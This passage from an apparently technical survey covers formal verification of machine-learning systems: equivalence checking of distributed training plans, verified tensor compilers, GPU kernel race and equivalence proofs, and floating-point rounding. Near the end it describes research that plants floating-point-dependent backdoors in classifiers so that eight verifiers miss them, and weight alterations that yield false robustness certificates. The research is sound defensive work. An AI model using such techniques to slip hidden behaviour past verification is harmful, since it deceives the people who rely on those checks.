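A direct formula for a model with hundreds of billions of parameters would be too large for any solver. TrainVerify therefore cuts both plans into matching stages. The training framework, nnScaler, records how it splits each tensor, and the checker uses these records to place the cuts. If every pair of stages is equivalent, so are the full plans.

TrainVerify also shrinks the tensors. Every entry of a matrix product follows the same formula, so checking a few entries can be enough to verify the rest. The checker must keep at least two terms in each sum, because with only one term a missing addition would go unnoticed. Lu's team proved that, for operations that apply one formula at regularly spaced positions, equivalence at the reduced sizes implies equivalence at full size. They gave a separate argument for sums. Operations that don't follow this pattern, such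 as looking up a token's vector in a table, needed special treatment.

With these reductions, TrainVerify took eight hours to check a plan for training the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3 on 8,192 GPUs. The check ran on a machine with 32 processor cores and 1.34 terabytes of memory. Eight hours is short compared with weeks of training. The checking time doesn't depend on the original tensor sizes, but it grows with the number of layers and devices.

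The most instructive new bug was in nnScaler's example code, which split a text between devices but did not split the table of position information to match. With eight tokens on two devices, the second device would have treated the fifth token as the first, even though every tensor still had a permitted shape.

Zulkifli and colleagues argue that an SMT solver is heavier than this problem requires, because the two graphs are mostly identical. Scalify tracks how each distributed tensor relates to the original, for example as one piece of it or as one term of a sum that equals it. In the multiplication above, each device holds one term until the all-reduce adds the terms to get the full value. If the all-reduce is missing, Scalify flags the later operation that uses the incomplete value. When several layers have the same structure, Scalify checks that structure only once.

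The Scalify paper reports that TrainVerify takes days on Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters, although the published version of TrainVerify gives eight hours for that size. Even the eight-hour figure isn't fairly comparable with Scalify's time of less than three minutes, because TrainVerify checked a training step with gradients on thousands of GPUs, while Scalify checked inference on 32 cores of Amazon's accelerators. Still, Scalify needed only a six-core processor with 16 gigabytes of memory, so developers could run it after every change.

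Scalify is particularly good at finding layout errors. A simplified version of one known bug in Amazon's software involves two sentences of two tokens each, A₁A₂ and B₁B₂. The program stored the tokens in the order A₁, B₁, A₂, B₂ and then reshaped this list into two rows, (A₁, B₁) and (A₂, B₂). The result had the right shape, but each row mixed the two sentences. The fix was to reshape the list so that each row held one token position, and then swap rows and columns. TensorRight could not express the rule behind such a fix, because it has no reshape operation.

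The five new bugs were also in Amazon's frameworks and included wrongly split tensors and inconsistent number formats. Scalify missed two of the 19 known bugs because they arose outside the captured graph. Its guarantee depends on 25 general rules, handwritten in about 6,500 lines of code, which Zulkifli and colleagues assume are correct.

Hand-written rules become impractical when different teams wrote the two programs. Emerge compares models in Transformers, a widely used library from Hugging Face, with their versions in vLLM, which is built for speed. In GPT-2, for example, one library stores the transpose of the other's weight matrix, and the two use different operations for the same linear layer. Emerge runs both programs on the same input and looks for intermediate results that agree. For each matching pair, it generates a general rule that would explain the agreement, then tries to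 confirm the rule before using it.

Across five models, Emerge generated 86 rules, counting repeats. An SMT solver proved 64, but the other 22 passed only random tests because they involved operations, such as fused attention kernels, that the solver could not analyse. An equivalence that relies on any of these 22 is well tested but not proved. Zhan and colleagues saw no wrong results from these rules, though they acknowledge the risk. Emerge also matches weights by comparing their stored values with a default tolerance of 0.01, so slightly different weights could pass as equal.

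It is still useful for finding bugs. In one of the eight new cases, vLLM lacked a scaling step that the first Qwen model needs for long inputs. The error affected the default configuration, but only when an input exceeded the model's basic context length. Emerge missed two known bugs because its test inputs never reached the branches that contained them.

All three checkers assume that their definitions of the operations match what the chips do. Writing 40 such definitions for TrainVerify took 32 hours and about 500 lines of code, so adding operations takes little work, but nobody has proved that the kernels match these definitions. The solvers also calculate with real numbers, where the order of addition doesn't affect the result, whereas in floating-point arithmetic it can.

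### What if the reference program is wrong?

An equivalence proof can't reveal a mistake that both programs share, such as the same wrong layer.

Lu and colleagues reply that the one-device program is close to the model's mathematical definition, and that developers usually examine it carefully. Zulkifli and colleagues trust it more because it has not gone through complex transformations. This answer is reasonable, though incomplete. A person can read and test a model for one device, but not a plan for 8,192 GPUs. The errors that such proofs rule out are also common, since Lu's team counted 79 bugs specific to parallel execution in three training systems.

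However, TrainVerify's reference is a plan traced from the developer's code, rather than the code itself. The same framework, nnScaler, traces the code and produces both plans, so a tracing error could appear in both and the proof would still succeed. TrainVerify also adds its own version of some calculations that the graphs leave out, such as the size of the overall gradient.

Sometimes developers deliberately make the distributed program differ from the reference. When training DeepSeek-V3, a system may reduce communication by sending each token only to experts on some of the machines. To prove equivalence, TrainVerify lets the user replace this restricted choice of experts with the original one. The proof then covers everything except the approximation, whose effect on the model still has to be tested.

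Emerge, by contrast, does not require either of the two programs it compares to be correct. One of the new bugs it found was in Transformers, the library that others treat as the reference. The library's faster attention routine silently ignored a GPT-2 setting that controls the scaling of attention scores. The developers have since fixed this. vLLM ignored the same setting, so comparing only the two faulty routines could have found them equivalent.

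Ruling out a mistake that both programs share requires a specification written independently of them, such as the formula for the linear layer and ReLU in the first section. Writing one is practical for a single layer on one device. An equivalence proof can then extend the single-layer result to thousands of devices without a separate specification for the distributed plan.

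## Can tensor compilers and GPU kernels be verified?

The graph-equivalence proofs in the previous section hold on a real chip only if the kernels and the lower layers of the compiler are also correct. In XLA, Cano and colleagues' automated searches found the most defects in the lowest layer.

### Proving a compiler or checking its output

A compiler C turns a program p into C(p). If ⟦p⟧ is the function that p computes, a proof of the compiler establishes

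$$\forall p:\ [\![C(p)]\!]=[\![p]\!]$$

for every program in the source language. Translation validation checks this equation for one p at a time, after each compilation.

The faulty compiler from the first section applies the ReLU before adding the bias. Anyone trying to prove it correct would get stuck at the rule that merges these two operations and find the error before release. A validator would compare max(0, z + b) with max(0, z) + b, find a counterexample such as z = −3 and b = 0.5, and reject that one compilation. Once a compiler is proved correct, its output needs no further checks, but every new optimization needs a new proof. A validator doesn't depend on how the compiler works, so engineers can keep changing the compiler, but it has to check every compilation and may time out.

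ATL is a small functional language in which programs define arrays by formulas and never change them. *Verified Tensor-Program Optimization Via High-level Scheduling Rewrites* (Liu, Bernstein and colleagues, 2022) lets programmers optimize an ATL program by choosing rewrites, each with a proof in Coq (now Rocq). The result is still an ATL program, so a compiler has to turn it into loops that write to memory. In *A Verified Compiler for a Functional Tensor Language*, Liu, Bernstein and colleagues (2024) proved such a compiler correct. While working on the proof, they found that their previously published translation was wrong for some programs. They added a type system that rejects unsafe programs, and the theorem covers every program that passes it. The compiled code is about as fast as code from Halide, an established language for image processing. The proof does not cover the ordinary C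 compiler that then translates the loops. *A Mechanized Algebra of Verified Data Structures for Optimizing Sparse Tensor Programs* (Liu, Bernstein and colleagues, 2026) extends ATL to formats that save space when most entries of a tensor are zero.

*HELIX* (Zaliva, Zakowski and colleagues, 2025) combines both methods. Its source language, HCOL, consists of formulas on vectors of real numbers. An existing code generator, SPIRAL, searches for a fast way to compute a formula. SPIRAL is unverified, so HELIX repeats its rewrites in Coq and proves them correct for that formula, which is translation validation. The final translation, into the intermediate representation of the compiler toolkit LLVM, uses a compiler that the team proved correct once. Their main example is a safety monitor for a robot. The proof stops at LLVM's representation and leaves the translation to machine code to other projects.

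Neither system accepts PyTorch code, so someone has to write the computation in ATL or HCOL. Both proofs cover sequential code rather than GPU kernels.

mlir-tv, which Seongwon Bang and colleagues presented in 2022, works with existing compilers built on MLIR. It takes an MLIR program before and after a compiler step, turns both into logical formulas and has an SMT solver look for an input on which they differ. At first it models floating-point operations only roughly, so it may fail to confirm a correct step and have to try again with a more precise model. The team used it to validate high-level optimizations of small models such as MobileNet, after splitting the models into parts. The guarantee ends with the MLIR program that comes out of the step.

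Absar explains that the order in which MLIR's standard rewriting engine applies its rules can change the resulting program. Validation therefore suits MLIR, because a validator only has to check the result, whereas a proof of the compiler has to cover every order.

*Verification of Compiler-to-Accelerator Mappings for Machine Learning Accelerators* (Gaonkar, He and colleagues, 2026) extends the proof to the accelerator. An accelerator's compiler may replace a whole linear layer with a few commands that configure the chip and start it, and one command can do the work of 27 loops. In the paper's tool, Bolt, a user rewrites the source program so that its loops line up with the hardware's, states how the program and the hardware each arrange tensors in memory, and leaves the rest of the proof to an SMT solver. The largest proof, for a linear layer on the open-source accelerator FlexASR, involved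 29 loops nested up to seven deep. It holds for particular tensor sizes and assumes that the circuit matches a formal model of the accelerator's commands.

Gaonkar and colleagues contrast Bolt with another group's compiler, which validates each small step as it compiles code for a family of reconfigurable chips. That compiler helps the proof by supplying information about how it scheduled operations and placed data. Bolt doesn't need this information, so it also works for mappings that somebody else wrote.

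### A parallel sum on four threads

GPU kernels are harder to verify than these loops because thousands of threads run at once. A kernel launch starts a grid of blocks, each with up to 1,024 threads in groups of 32 called warps. The threads of a block can exchange data through a small, fast shared memory, and all threads can access the large global memory. A barrier makes every thread in a block wait until all of them have reached it.

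This kernel adds four numbers with one block of four threads. It is written in CUDA, NVIDIA's dialect of C++ for GPUs:

```cuda
__global__ void sum4(const float *x, float *out) {
    __shared__ float buf[4];
    int t = threadIdx.x;
    buf[t] = x[t];
    __syncthreads();
    if (t < 2) buf[t] += buf[t + 2];
    __syncthreads();
    if (t == 0) *out = buf[0] + buf[1];
}
```

For x = (1, 2, 3, 4), each thread copies one number into shared memory. After the first barrier, thread 0 computes 1 + 3 = 4 while thread 1 computes 2 + 4 = 6. After the second barrier, thread 0 adds the two sums and stores 10.

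Without the second barrier, thread 0 may reach the last line before thread 1 has stored its 6. In that case, thread 0 reads the old value 2 and stores 4 + 2 = 6. This is a data race, which occurs when two threads access the same location, at least one of them writes, and nothing determines which access comes first.

A test could easily miss this error. Threads 0 and 1 belong to the same warp, and older GPUs ran the threads of a warp in step, so thread 1 would finish in time. *Equivalence Checking of ML GPU Kernels* (Driscoll, Dubey et al., 2026) mentions a widely cited GPU tutorial that relies on this behavior, although NVIDIA stopped guaranteeing it after CUDA 9.0.

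A misplaced barrier can also break a kernel. If the second barrier were inside `if (t < 2)`, threads 2 and 3 would never reach it, and threads 0 and 1 might wait forever.

### Weak ordering and asynchronous copies

Suppose a thread in one block writes 42 to `data` and then 1 to `ready`. A thread in another block waits until `ready` is 1 and then reads `data`. It may still get the old value, because the GPU may make the two writes visible out of order. A memory model defines which values a read may return. NVIDIA publishes one for PTX, the documented instruction set that CUDA compiles to, and Daniel Lustig and colleagues formalized it in 2019. PTX provides special writes and reads that enforce the order, but only among threads within a specified scope. Block scope would not be enough here, because the two threads are in different blocks.

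Most kernel verifiers first prove that barriers or similar instructions order every pair of conflicting accesses. Each read can then return only one value, so the tool can analyse the threads as if they ran one after another, without fully modelling weak ordering. This works for the sum above, but a kernel whose blocks communicate through flags like `ready` needs a tool with rules for those flags.

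Recent GPUs add units that copy data and multiply matrices in the background. *SentryWard* (Wu, Vennam et al., 2026) describes a matrix multiplication in which one warp requests copies of the next piece of input while another requests multiplication of the current piece. Neither warp waits for the work to finish, so a copy must not overwrite a piece that the multiplication still needs, and the multiplication must not start before its input has arrived.

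The special barrier for this purpose counts the arrivals and the bytes still outstanding, and releases the waiting threads when both counts are zero. Suppose one arrival remains. If the copying warp registers the copy's size before it arrives, the byte count stays above zero until the copy finishes. If the warp arrives first, both counts are briefly zero, and the barrier may release the other warp before the copy has begun. A verifier therefore has to check the order in which the counts change, as well as whether the program contains a barrier.

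### Safe, free of races, or correct

Three properties need separate proofs, and `sum4` can violate each of them on its own:

- Memory safety means that no thread accesses memory outside its arrays. Launching the kernel with five threads breaks it, because thread 4 reads `x[4]`.
- Freedom from data races means that synchronization orders all conflicting accesses. Removing the second barrier breaks it.
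- Functional equivalence means that the kernel computes the same function as a reference. Changing the last `+` to `-` breaks only this property, since the kernel then reliably returns 4 − 6 = −2.

Some tools also prove that no thread waits forever at a barrier.

Ordinary tests can be very weak on all three. KernelBench has 250 PyTorch tasks for which AI models have to write fast kernels. Martínez and Sorensen (2026) examined the benchmark's softmax test in *The Next Frontier for AI-Generated Kernels*. The test accepted a kernel with a missing barrier, one that left out half of the results, and one that stored every result one position too far to the right. Many of the correct values were about 0.0000025, while the test allowed errors of 0.0001, so a zero would have passed for those entries.

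### Checking safety with permissions

In 2012, Adam Betts and colleagues presented GPUVerify, a tool that automatically proves that a GPU kernel has no races and that its threads reach barriers together. A race always involves two threads, so the tool checks an arbitrary pair of threads and records what each reads and writes. *Contract-Based General-Purpose GPU Programming* (2014) compares it with PUG, an earlier tool that encodes a kernel's possible executions as formulas for an SMT solver. GPUVerify doesn't prove that a kernel computes the right function, and it doesn't support many of the features that fast kernels now use.

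VerCors, a verifier for parallel programs, instead uses permissions, as Nagini does for Python. A thread needs the full permission for a location to write to it, and any fraction of that permission to read it. The fractions for one location cannot add up to more than 1. In `sum4`, thread 1 holds the full permission for `buf[1]` while it adds its two numbers. At the second barrier, it can give thread 0 a fraction of that permission so that thread 0 can read the result. Without the barrier, thread 0 has no permission for `buf[1]`, and the proof fails at the last line.

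These permissions have to be written as annotations in the code, and *ProofWright* (Chatterjee, Zagieboylo and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write them. VerCors checks the annotations, and the model revises any that fail. The process takes about three minutes per kernel. A wrong annotation can make the proof fail, but it can't make VerCors accept a false proof. For equivalence, a second agent writes proofs in Rocq using a library of mathematical definitions of tensor operations. ProofWright proved memory safety and race freedom for up to 74% of the kernels that a language model had written for KernelBench Level 1, but equivalence for only 14%.

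One kernel passed its tests despite having a race. It computes a sigmoid four entries at a time, and when the length is not a multiple of 4, several blocks can write the same leftover entry. The race is forbidden but would rarely do any damage, because in the printed code it can happen only when blocks have one or two threads, and the colliding threads would write the same number.

*KernelArmor* (Chatterjee, Ibn Zaid et al., 2026) presents a later NVIDIA tool that proves only safety but supports tensor cores (units for small matrix products), asynchronous copies and other advanced features. The tool found a more harmful race in an AI-optimized kernel that reads gradients from a cache and then sets the cache entries to zero. If two positions in a text share an entry, two blocks handle it at once. If one block clears the entry before the other has read it, the other gets zeros instead of the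 gradient.

KernelArmor examined 740 programs containing 1,370 kernels. It proved 11.4% of the programs safe and reported potential bugs in 78.6%. Not all of these would affect users. For example, one kernel loads eight bias values at a time, which the tool correctly reports as unsafe for a bias with a single entry, but callers may never supply one. The reports are still useful for repair. When the team added the tool to a loop in which an agent optimized kernels, all 77 runs ended with a verified kernel, and these kernels kept 99% of the speedup the agent achieved without verification.

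### Comparing formulas at fixed sizes

Driscoll and colleagues prove kernels equivalent by running them on symbols instead of numbers. Their tool, Volta, works on PTX. It runs each thread in turn until that thread reaches a barrier, and records which shared locations each thread has used since the last barrier.

For `sum4` without its second barrier, thread 0 runs to the end and reads `buf[1]` on the way. Thread 1 then writes to `buf[1]`, and Volta reports a race. With the barrier in place, it finds no race and obtains the output

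$$(x_0+x_2)+(x_1+x_3),$$

which equals the reference $x_0+x_1+x_2+x_3$ for all real numbers. The team proved in the proof assistant Agda that if one order of running the threads shows no race or deadlock, every other order gives the same formula. That is why a single run is enough.

Formulas from real kernels are harder to compare. A plain softmax divides $e^{x_i}$ by the sum of all $e^{x_j}$. FlashAttention, a fast method for the attention layers of language models, first subtracts the largest input M from every $x_i$. The results are equal because the factor $e^{-M}$ cancels from the numerator and denominator. Driscoll and colleagues proved that an algorithm can decide whether such equations hold if they are made of polynomials and exponentials of polynomials. Volta checked the formulas for convolutions, matrix products and several kinds of attention in less than three minutes each. It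 needs fixed tensor sizes, compares kernels one block at a time, and doesn't support the asynchronous barriers described above.

*RACER* (Vu and Tan, 2026) uses the same idea to look for bugs in 2,408 kernels from 41 public code collections. The Racer tool also handles several blocks, successive launches and asynchronous copies. To save time, it proves one entry from each group of output entries that follow the same pattern and transfers the proof to the others. It found 82 bugs, of which 76 were new and 41 have been confirmed so far.

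One bug was in a normalization kernel that recovers a variance v from the stored value $r=1/\sqrt{v+\epsilon}$. The correct formula is $1/r^2-\epsilon$, but the kernel added ε instead of subtracting it, so it returned v + 2ε. With ε = 0.00001 and v = 1, the result is 1.00002, which passes a test with a tolerance. When v is also 0.00001, the result is three times too large, but random test data rarely has a variance that small. Comparing the exact formulas exposes the error immediately.

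Racer found 82 bugs. Vu and Tan estimate that even an ideal test against a reference could have found only 47 of them. NVIDIA's own checking tool, Compute Sanitizer, found 18, and Volta found 9. This comparison favors Racer because it includes only bugs that Racer found.

SentryWard was built for kernels that divide copying and computing among warps. It first proves that the barriers impose the same order in every possible execution. It then checks that this order separates all conflicting accesses before comparing formulas. The proofs can also make kernels faster. Wu and colleagues used the tool to find unnecessary synchronization in 95 kernels. They removed 37.7% of the synchronization points those kernels execute, which made some kernels up to 15% faster.

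### Writing the proof along with the kernel

*Kuiper* (Martínez, Köpcke and colleagues, 2026) uses a language designed for proofs. A Kuiper program contains the kernel, the permissions each thread needs and a statement of what the kernel computes. A checker verifies all of this before the program becomes CUDA code. For matrix multiplication, the team proves that each thread writes the correct value into one cell, then combines these results into a proof about the whole matrix. The proofs cover a fast version that uses tensor cores and is competitive in speed with NVIDIA's cuBLAS library. One proof also covers many number types, memory layouts and tile sizes, so the team can search for the fastest variant without proving each one again.

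Kuiper does not guarantee that a kernel finishes, and it can't yet express the rule that all threads of a block must wait at the same barrier instruction. *Source-to-Source Transformations for GPU Code Generation* also raises the practical objection that users have to verify the final, fully optimized kernel. To reduce this work, the 2026 thesis presents OptiGPU, which builds on an existing framework that carries proofs along with the code.

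Martínez and Sorensen used coding agents to write Kuiper solutions for all 100 tasks in KernelBench Level 1, each with a proof of what it computes. This result isn't directly comparable with ProofWright's 14%, because ProofWright had to work with whatever CUDA code a model had written, whereas these agents could choose implementations they could prove.

*LARK* (Zhang, Nie et al., 2026) uses agents to verify existing kernels written in PTX, CUDA or HIP, AMD's counterpart to CUDA. People define in Lean what each GPU instruction and each PyTorch operation does. Fixed rules then build a Lean model of each kernel from these definitions, and agents divide it into pieces and prove that the pieces together match the PyTorch reference. Lean checks every step, so people only have to review the definitions, which they can do before anyone writes the kernel. However, LARK proves equivalence but not full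 memory safety, because the GPU in its model has unlimited memory. A kernel that returns the right tensor can therefore pass even if it also writes beyond the end of another array.

Many production kernels use features that Kuiper doesn't support. Vedadi Gargary, Ebner and colleagues (2026), in *RESOLVE*, work around this in three steps:

1. A tester delays some memory operations and checks whether the kernel's output changes, which would reveal a race.
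2. Agents rewrite the kernel and its reference as simpler programs with little concurrency. The tester compares these with the originals bit by bit.
3. Agents translate the simple versions into Kuiper and prove that both compute the same function.

Only the last step is a proof. The first step could miss a rare race, and a simplified program could differ from the original on an untested input. But the method works on kernels that no verifier can handle directly. It found four previously unreported problems in three "mega-kernels", which run an entire model in one launch. All four involved global memory shared between blocks, where an ordinary block barrier doesn't help.

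| Tool | Approach | Kernels covered | Bugs found | Main unproved assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProofWright | Agents write annotations for VerCors and proofs in Rocq | KernelBench Level 1: up to 74% safe, 14% equivalent | Errors that tests had missed | VerCors's model of CUDA |
| Volta | Compares formulas derived from PTX | Convolutions, matrix products and attention at fixed sizes | 9 of Racer's 82 | Real arithmetic; model of PTX |
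| Kuiper | Own language with built-in proofs | Fast matrix products; all 100 Level 1 tasks | Not a bug finder | Model and generation of CUDA; barrier placement |
| Racer | Compares formulas, including across blocks | 2,408 checked | 82, of which 41 confirmed | Exact arithmetic; model of PTX |
| RESOLVE | Tests for races, then proves simplified copies | KernelBench, fused matrix products, three mega-kernels | Two wrong KernelBench kernels, four mega-kernel problems | Race freedom; match between copies and originals |
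| KernelArmor | Agents write annotations for an extended VerCors | 740 programs, 11.4% safe | Potential bugs in 78.6% | Library calls; model of CUDA |
| SentryWard | Proves the order of events, then compares formulas | 189 configurations, 105 verified | 64 flagged; fixes in four libraries | Memory model; real arithmetic |
| LARK | Agents write Lean proofs | 10 of 12 simple and 5 of 5 fused benchmark kernels; 9 of 10 from production | One new race | Lean definitions; exact arithmetic; array bounds |

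### Why tools prove safety more often than equivalence

The specification for safety is the same for every kernel, so a tool can apply it without a description of what the kernel computes. Proving equivalence requires a separate definition for each operation, such as softmax or convolution. ProofWright could prove equivalence only for some element-wise kernels, partly because its Rocq library has to define every operation first.

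Safety and equivalence also require different kinds of proof. The safety of `sum4` depends on thread numbers, array sizes and barriers, not on the values in `x`. Equivalence depends on every value, including partial results inside loops. To prove a matrix product correct for all sizes, someone has to state what the running total contains after each step, which can be hard to work out for a heavily optimized kernel.

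Volta and SentryWard mostly avoid this by fixing the sizes. A loop with 64 steps becomes 64 operations, and the tool can calculate the final formula without such a statement. This is why they can prove equivalence for complicated attention kernels automatically, but the proof doesn't cover a loop with 65 steps. That restriction is minor for models that a framework compiles separately for each size, as JAX normally does, but serious for a library that accepts tensors of any size.

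### Vendor libraries and undocumented machine code

Proofs about PTX don't cover the machine code that the GPU runs. NVIDIA's closed-source compiler translates PTX into this code, called SASS, which differs between chip generations and which NVIDIA documents only sparsely. The compiler also optimizes, so it could incorrectly reorder or remove instructions in verified PTX. Proofs about CUDA code also depend on the compiler that translates CUDA into PTX.

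The proofs also depend on formal definitions of GPU behavior that may be wrong. Martínez and colleagues point out that neither CUDA nor the GPU hardware has an official formal semantics, so they based theirs on the documentation and earlier research. LARK's definitions come with measurements on real GPUs, which can reveal mistakes but can't cover every input. *Formalizing PTX in Lean to Prove GPU Kernel Correctness* (2026) is a separate attempt to formalize the same instruction set. Agreement between independent definitions would be evidence that they are correct, but they could all repeat an error in NVIDIA's documentation.

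Many programs also call vendor libraries such as cuBLAS and cuDNN. These come as binary files, with neither source code nor PTX, so none of the PTX verifiers can examine them. KernelArmor checks that a program passes large enough arrays to such a library and assumes that the library is correct. Recent findings cast doubt on that assumption. *Hunting CUDA Bugs at Scale with cuFuzz* (2026) reports 43 new bugs in 14 CUDA programs, 19 of them in commercial libraries. *SuperCollider* (2026) reports more than 90 data races in libraries and benchmarks, and one in the CUDA Programming Guide.

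RESOLVE's timing tests work directly on binaries, so they can check closed libraries for races, but they can't prove there are none. Gaonkar and colleagues could take their proofs down to the accelerator's commands because they chose two open-source accelerators that had formal models available. NVIDIA would have to publish a precise definition of SASS before outsiders could prove comparable results about the code that actually runs on its GPUs.

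## Do the proofs survive floating-point arithmetic?

Most of the equivalence proofs described so far treat the numbers in a tensor as exact real numbers. Chips store rounded numbers, so two programs that a tool has proved equal can still return different results.

### Rounding and the order of addition

A 32-bit floating-point number has a sign, an exponent and 24 significant binary digits. Just above 1, neighbouring numbers lie about 0.0000001 apart. Around 100,000,000 they lie 8 apart. After each operation, the chip normally rounds the exact result to the nearest number that the format can store. Adding 1 to 100,000,000 therefore has no effect, which is why the two groupings in the StableHLO example gave different results:

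$$(100{,}000{,}000+1)-100{,}000{,}000=0,\qquad (100{,}000{,}000-100{,}000{,}000)+1=1.$$

Addition of real numbers is associative, meaning that the grouping doesn't affect the result. Floating-point addition is not, and splitting a sum always changes the grouping. Take the numbers 10⁸, 1, −10⁸ and 1, whose exact sum is 2:

- A single thread that adds them from left to right gets 1.
- Two devices that each add one half of the list and then combine their results get 0, because both 1s disappear in rounding.
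- The kernel `sum4` from the previous section adds the first number to the third and the second to the fourth, and gets 2.

All three programs are equal over the reals, so a checker that uses real arithmetic accepts any of them in place of any other.

Fusing operations also changes results. Many chips can multiply and add in one instruction that rounds only once. The product 4097 × 4097 is 16,785,409, which needs 25 binary digits and rounds to 16,785,408. If a program then subtracts 16,785,408, it gets 0 with two separate instructions and the correct answer, 1, with the fused one.

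### Four possible specifications

A specification for numerical code has to say how much of this variation it allows.

| Specification | What an optimiser may do | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Bitwise equality | Move data, or assign the same rounded operations to other threads | Regroup a sum, fuse a multiplication with an addition, or keep extra digits |
| Proved error bound | Any of these, if the total error stays within the bound | Exceed the bound on any permitted input |
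| Equality over the reals | Apply any algebraic identity, however inaccurate | Change the mathematical function |
| Tested tolerance | Anything that passes the tests | Exceed the tolerance on a test input |

Requiring bitwise equality can rule out improvements. XLA tends to keep intermediate values in 32 bits when the program asks for 16, which would violate the requirement although it usually makes the result more accurate. Even replacing x + 0 with x violates it, because floating-point arithmetic has two zeros and −0 + 0 is +0.

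Equality over the reals has the opposite weakness, since a correct proof of it can permit a rewrite that gives wrong results in floating point. The variance of some numbers equals the mean of their squares minus the square of their mean, so an optimiser may use this formula instead of averaging the squared distances from the mean. For 10,000 and 10,002 the variance is 1, but in 32-bit floating point the mean of the squares and the square of the mean both round to 100,020,000, and the formula returns 0. A normalization layer that adds 0.00001 to the variance and divides by the square root of the result would then produce values about 316 times too large.

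Testing against a tolerance would probably catch that error if the test data included such numbers. But testing covers only the inputs tested, and the KernelBench softmax test showed that a tolerance can be larger than the results it is meant to check.

### The error bound for a sum

Let u be the largest relative error of one rounding, which is 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit numbers. An addition that doesn't overflow returns the exact sum multiplied by 1 + δ, where δ lies between −u and u. In a sum of n terms, each term passes through at most n − 1 additions. The computed sum ŝ therefore satisfies

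$$\Big|\hat s-\sum_{i=1}^n x_i\Big|\ \le\ \big((1+u)^{n-1}-1\big)\sum_{i=1}^n |x_i|$$

whatever the order of the additions. For 4,096 terms between −1 and 1, the right-hand side is at most about 1. If all the terms are positive, this means a relative error of at most 0.024%. If they nearly cancel, the possible error may be larger than the result.

An optimiser can regroup the sum by adding the terms in pairs, then the pair sums in pairs, and so on. Each term then passes through only 12 additions, which lowers the error bound to about 0.003. A specification that bounds the error would allow this change, but one that requires bitwise equality with the left-to-right sum would not.

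With standard 16-bit numbers, u is 2⁻¹¹, and the general error bound for adding 4,096 terms is more than six times the sum of their absolute values, which is too large to be useful. Proofs about long sums therefore depend on the hardware adding in higher precision, even if the inputs have only 16 bits.

### False robustness certificates

Rounding errors can also invalidate proofs about trained networks. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, attacked MIPVerify, a verifier designed to prove that an image classifier is robust around an input or find a counterexample. They darkened each test image until MIPVerify only just certified it. The network then almost misclassifies some nearby image, and random changes of up to 0.0000002 per pixel can be enough for rounding errors to cause a misclassification.

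They tried this on 32 images from each of two datasets, with five implementations of convolution available in PyTorch, and refuted the certificate in 82 of 320 cases. Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, accounted for 32 of the 82. The same network could therefore satisfy its certificate with one implementation and violate it with another. These images lay at the edge of what MIPVerify would certify, so the failure rate of about a quarter cannot be generalized to ordinary certificates.

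A natural response is to leave a safety margin. In *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, Murray (2026) tested whether that is enough. The test used a formally verified certifier that calculates with exact fractions and deliberately overestimates how sensitive a network is to changes in its input. For three normally trained networks, Murray found no false certificates for ordinary test images at the usual perturbation size.

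He then altered the network for handwritten digits by adding 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer and correcting for it in the output layer. Over the reals, the two changes almost exactly cancel. In 32-bit arithmetic, the large intermediate values cause large rounding errors that remain after the correction. The altered network still classified 98.33% of the test images correctly, and the certifier still certified 9,549 of 10,000, but at least 24 of those certificates were false. For a similarly altered network on the CIFAR-10 dataset, at least 370 certificates (7.9%) were false. The margin was adequate for the unaltered networks, but someone who controls the weights can defeat it.

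Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) argue in *No Soundness in the Real World* that this weakness affects the whole field. They call a verifier theoretically sound if its guarantees hold for the network when computed in exact real arithmetic, and practically sound only if those guarantees hold for every result the deployed network can return. Many verifiers control their own rounding errors, but this makes them only theoretically sound.

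To demonstrate the difference, the team planted backdoors that depend on the machine's arithmetic. One neuron computes 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴, which is 0 in 32-bit arithmetic and 1 in 64-bit. Another adds 512 ones, then adds 2²⁴ and subtracts it. The result is 512 when the terms are added from left to right, but 0 when 2²⁴ is added first, because rounding then removes each 1. The network uses such a value to decide whether to give wrong answers.

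None of the eight tested verifiers detected the backdoor based on precision or the backdoor based on the 512 ones. The second backdoor never activated in the eight software and hardware setups tested, but that doesn't guarantee it would stay inactive in others. An easier backdoor did activate. On a GPU with PyTorch, the network containing it classified 0.11% of images correctly when it received one at a time and 98.11% when it received ten at a time. All eight verifiers detected this backdoor.

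Szász and colleagues offer no practically sound verifier for varying orders of addition. Murray's new certifier comes close for simple dense networks, because its error bound holds for every order of the additions in a matrix product. Let m be the computed lead of the winning class over another class, L a bound on how fast this lead can change over the reals, and ε the size of the perturbation. The certifier accepts an input only if, for every other class,

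$$m-L\varepsilon-(E_{\text{centre}}+E_{\text{ball}})>0.$$

The first error term bounds the rounding error in the lead at the input, and the second bounds it at any permitted neighbour. The certifier also checks that no calculation overflows. It rejected all the false certificates found in the experiments and, except on CIFAR-10, rejected few valid ones. Murray proved the theory in Rocq, but the program that performs the calculations is unverified Python.

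Jia and Rinard suggest removing the rounding problem by using coarse numbers. If all inputs to a layer and all its weights are multiples of 1/16, every exact sum of products is a multiple of 1/256. As long as the computed sum is off by less than 1/512, rounding it to the nearest multiple of 1/256 recovers the exact value. All implementations then agree, and a proof over exact numbers applies to each of them. The network must, however, be trained to work well with such coarse numbers.

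### The arithmetic of tensor cores

Murray's bound assumes that the hardware follows IEEE 754, the standard that defines the rounding rules above. Tensor cores don't follow it, and NVIDIA's PTX documentation doesn't specify how they round or in what order they add, so researchers have to infer this from experiments.

Valpey, Li and colleagues (2025), in *An SMT Formalization of Mixed-Precision Matrix Multiplication*, wrote possible designs as logical formulas. An SMT solver found inputs on which the designs would give different results, and the team ran these on real chips to see which design fitted. For 16-bit inputs, the resulting model works as follows:

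1. The core multiplies several pairs of numbers exactly, four on the Volta and Turing generations and eight on Ampere.
2. It shifts the products and the running total to match the largest exponent among them, and cuts off the digits that no longer fit.
3. It adds everything, in any order, and adjusts the format of the result only once at the end.

Earlier researchers had mistaken this for IEEE rounding toward zero. For 2 − 2⁻⁴⁰, rounding toward zero gives the largest 32-bit number below 2, but a Volta core cuts off the small term during the shift and returns exactly 2. *Hawkeye* (2026), a later attempt to reproduce GPU results exactly, also finds that tensor cores cut off these digits.

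Ampere keeps one more digit than Volta during the shift. According to the model, if the core adds all three terms in one step, 2²⁴ + 1 − 2²⁴ gives 0 on Volta and 1 on Ampere. A proof of bitwise equality for one generation of GPUs may therefore not hold for the next.

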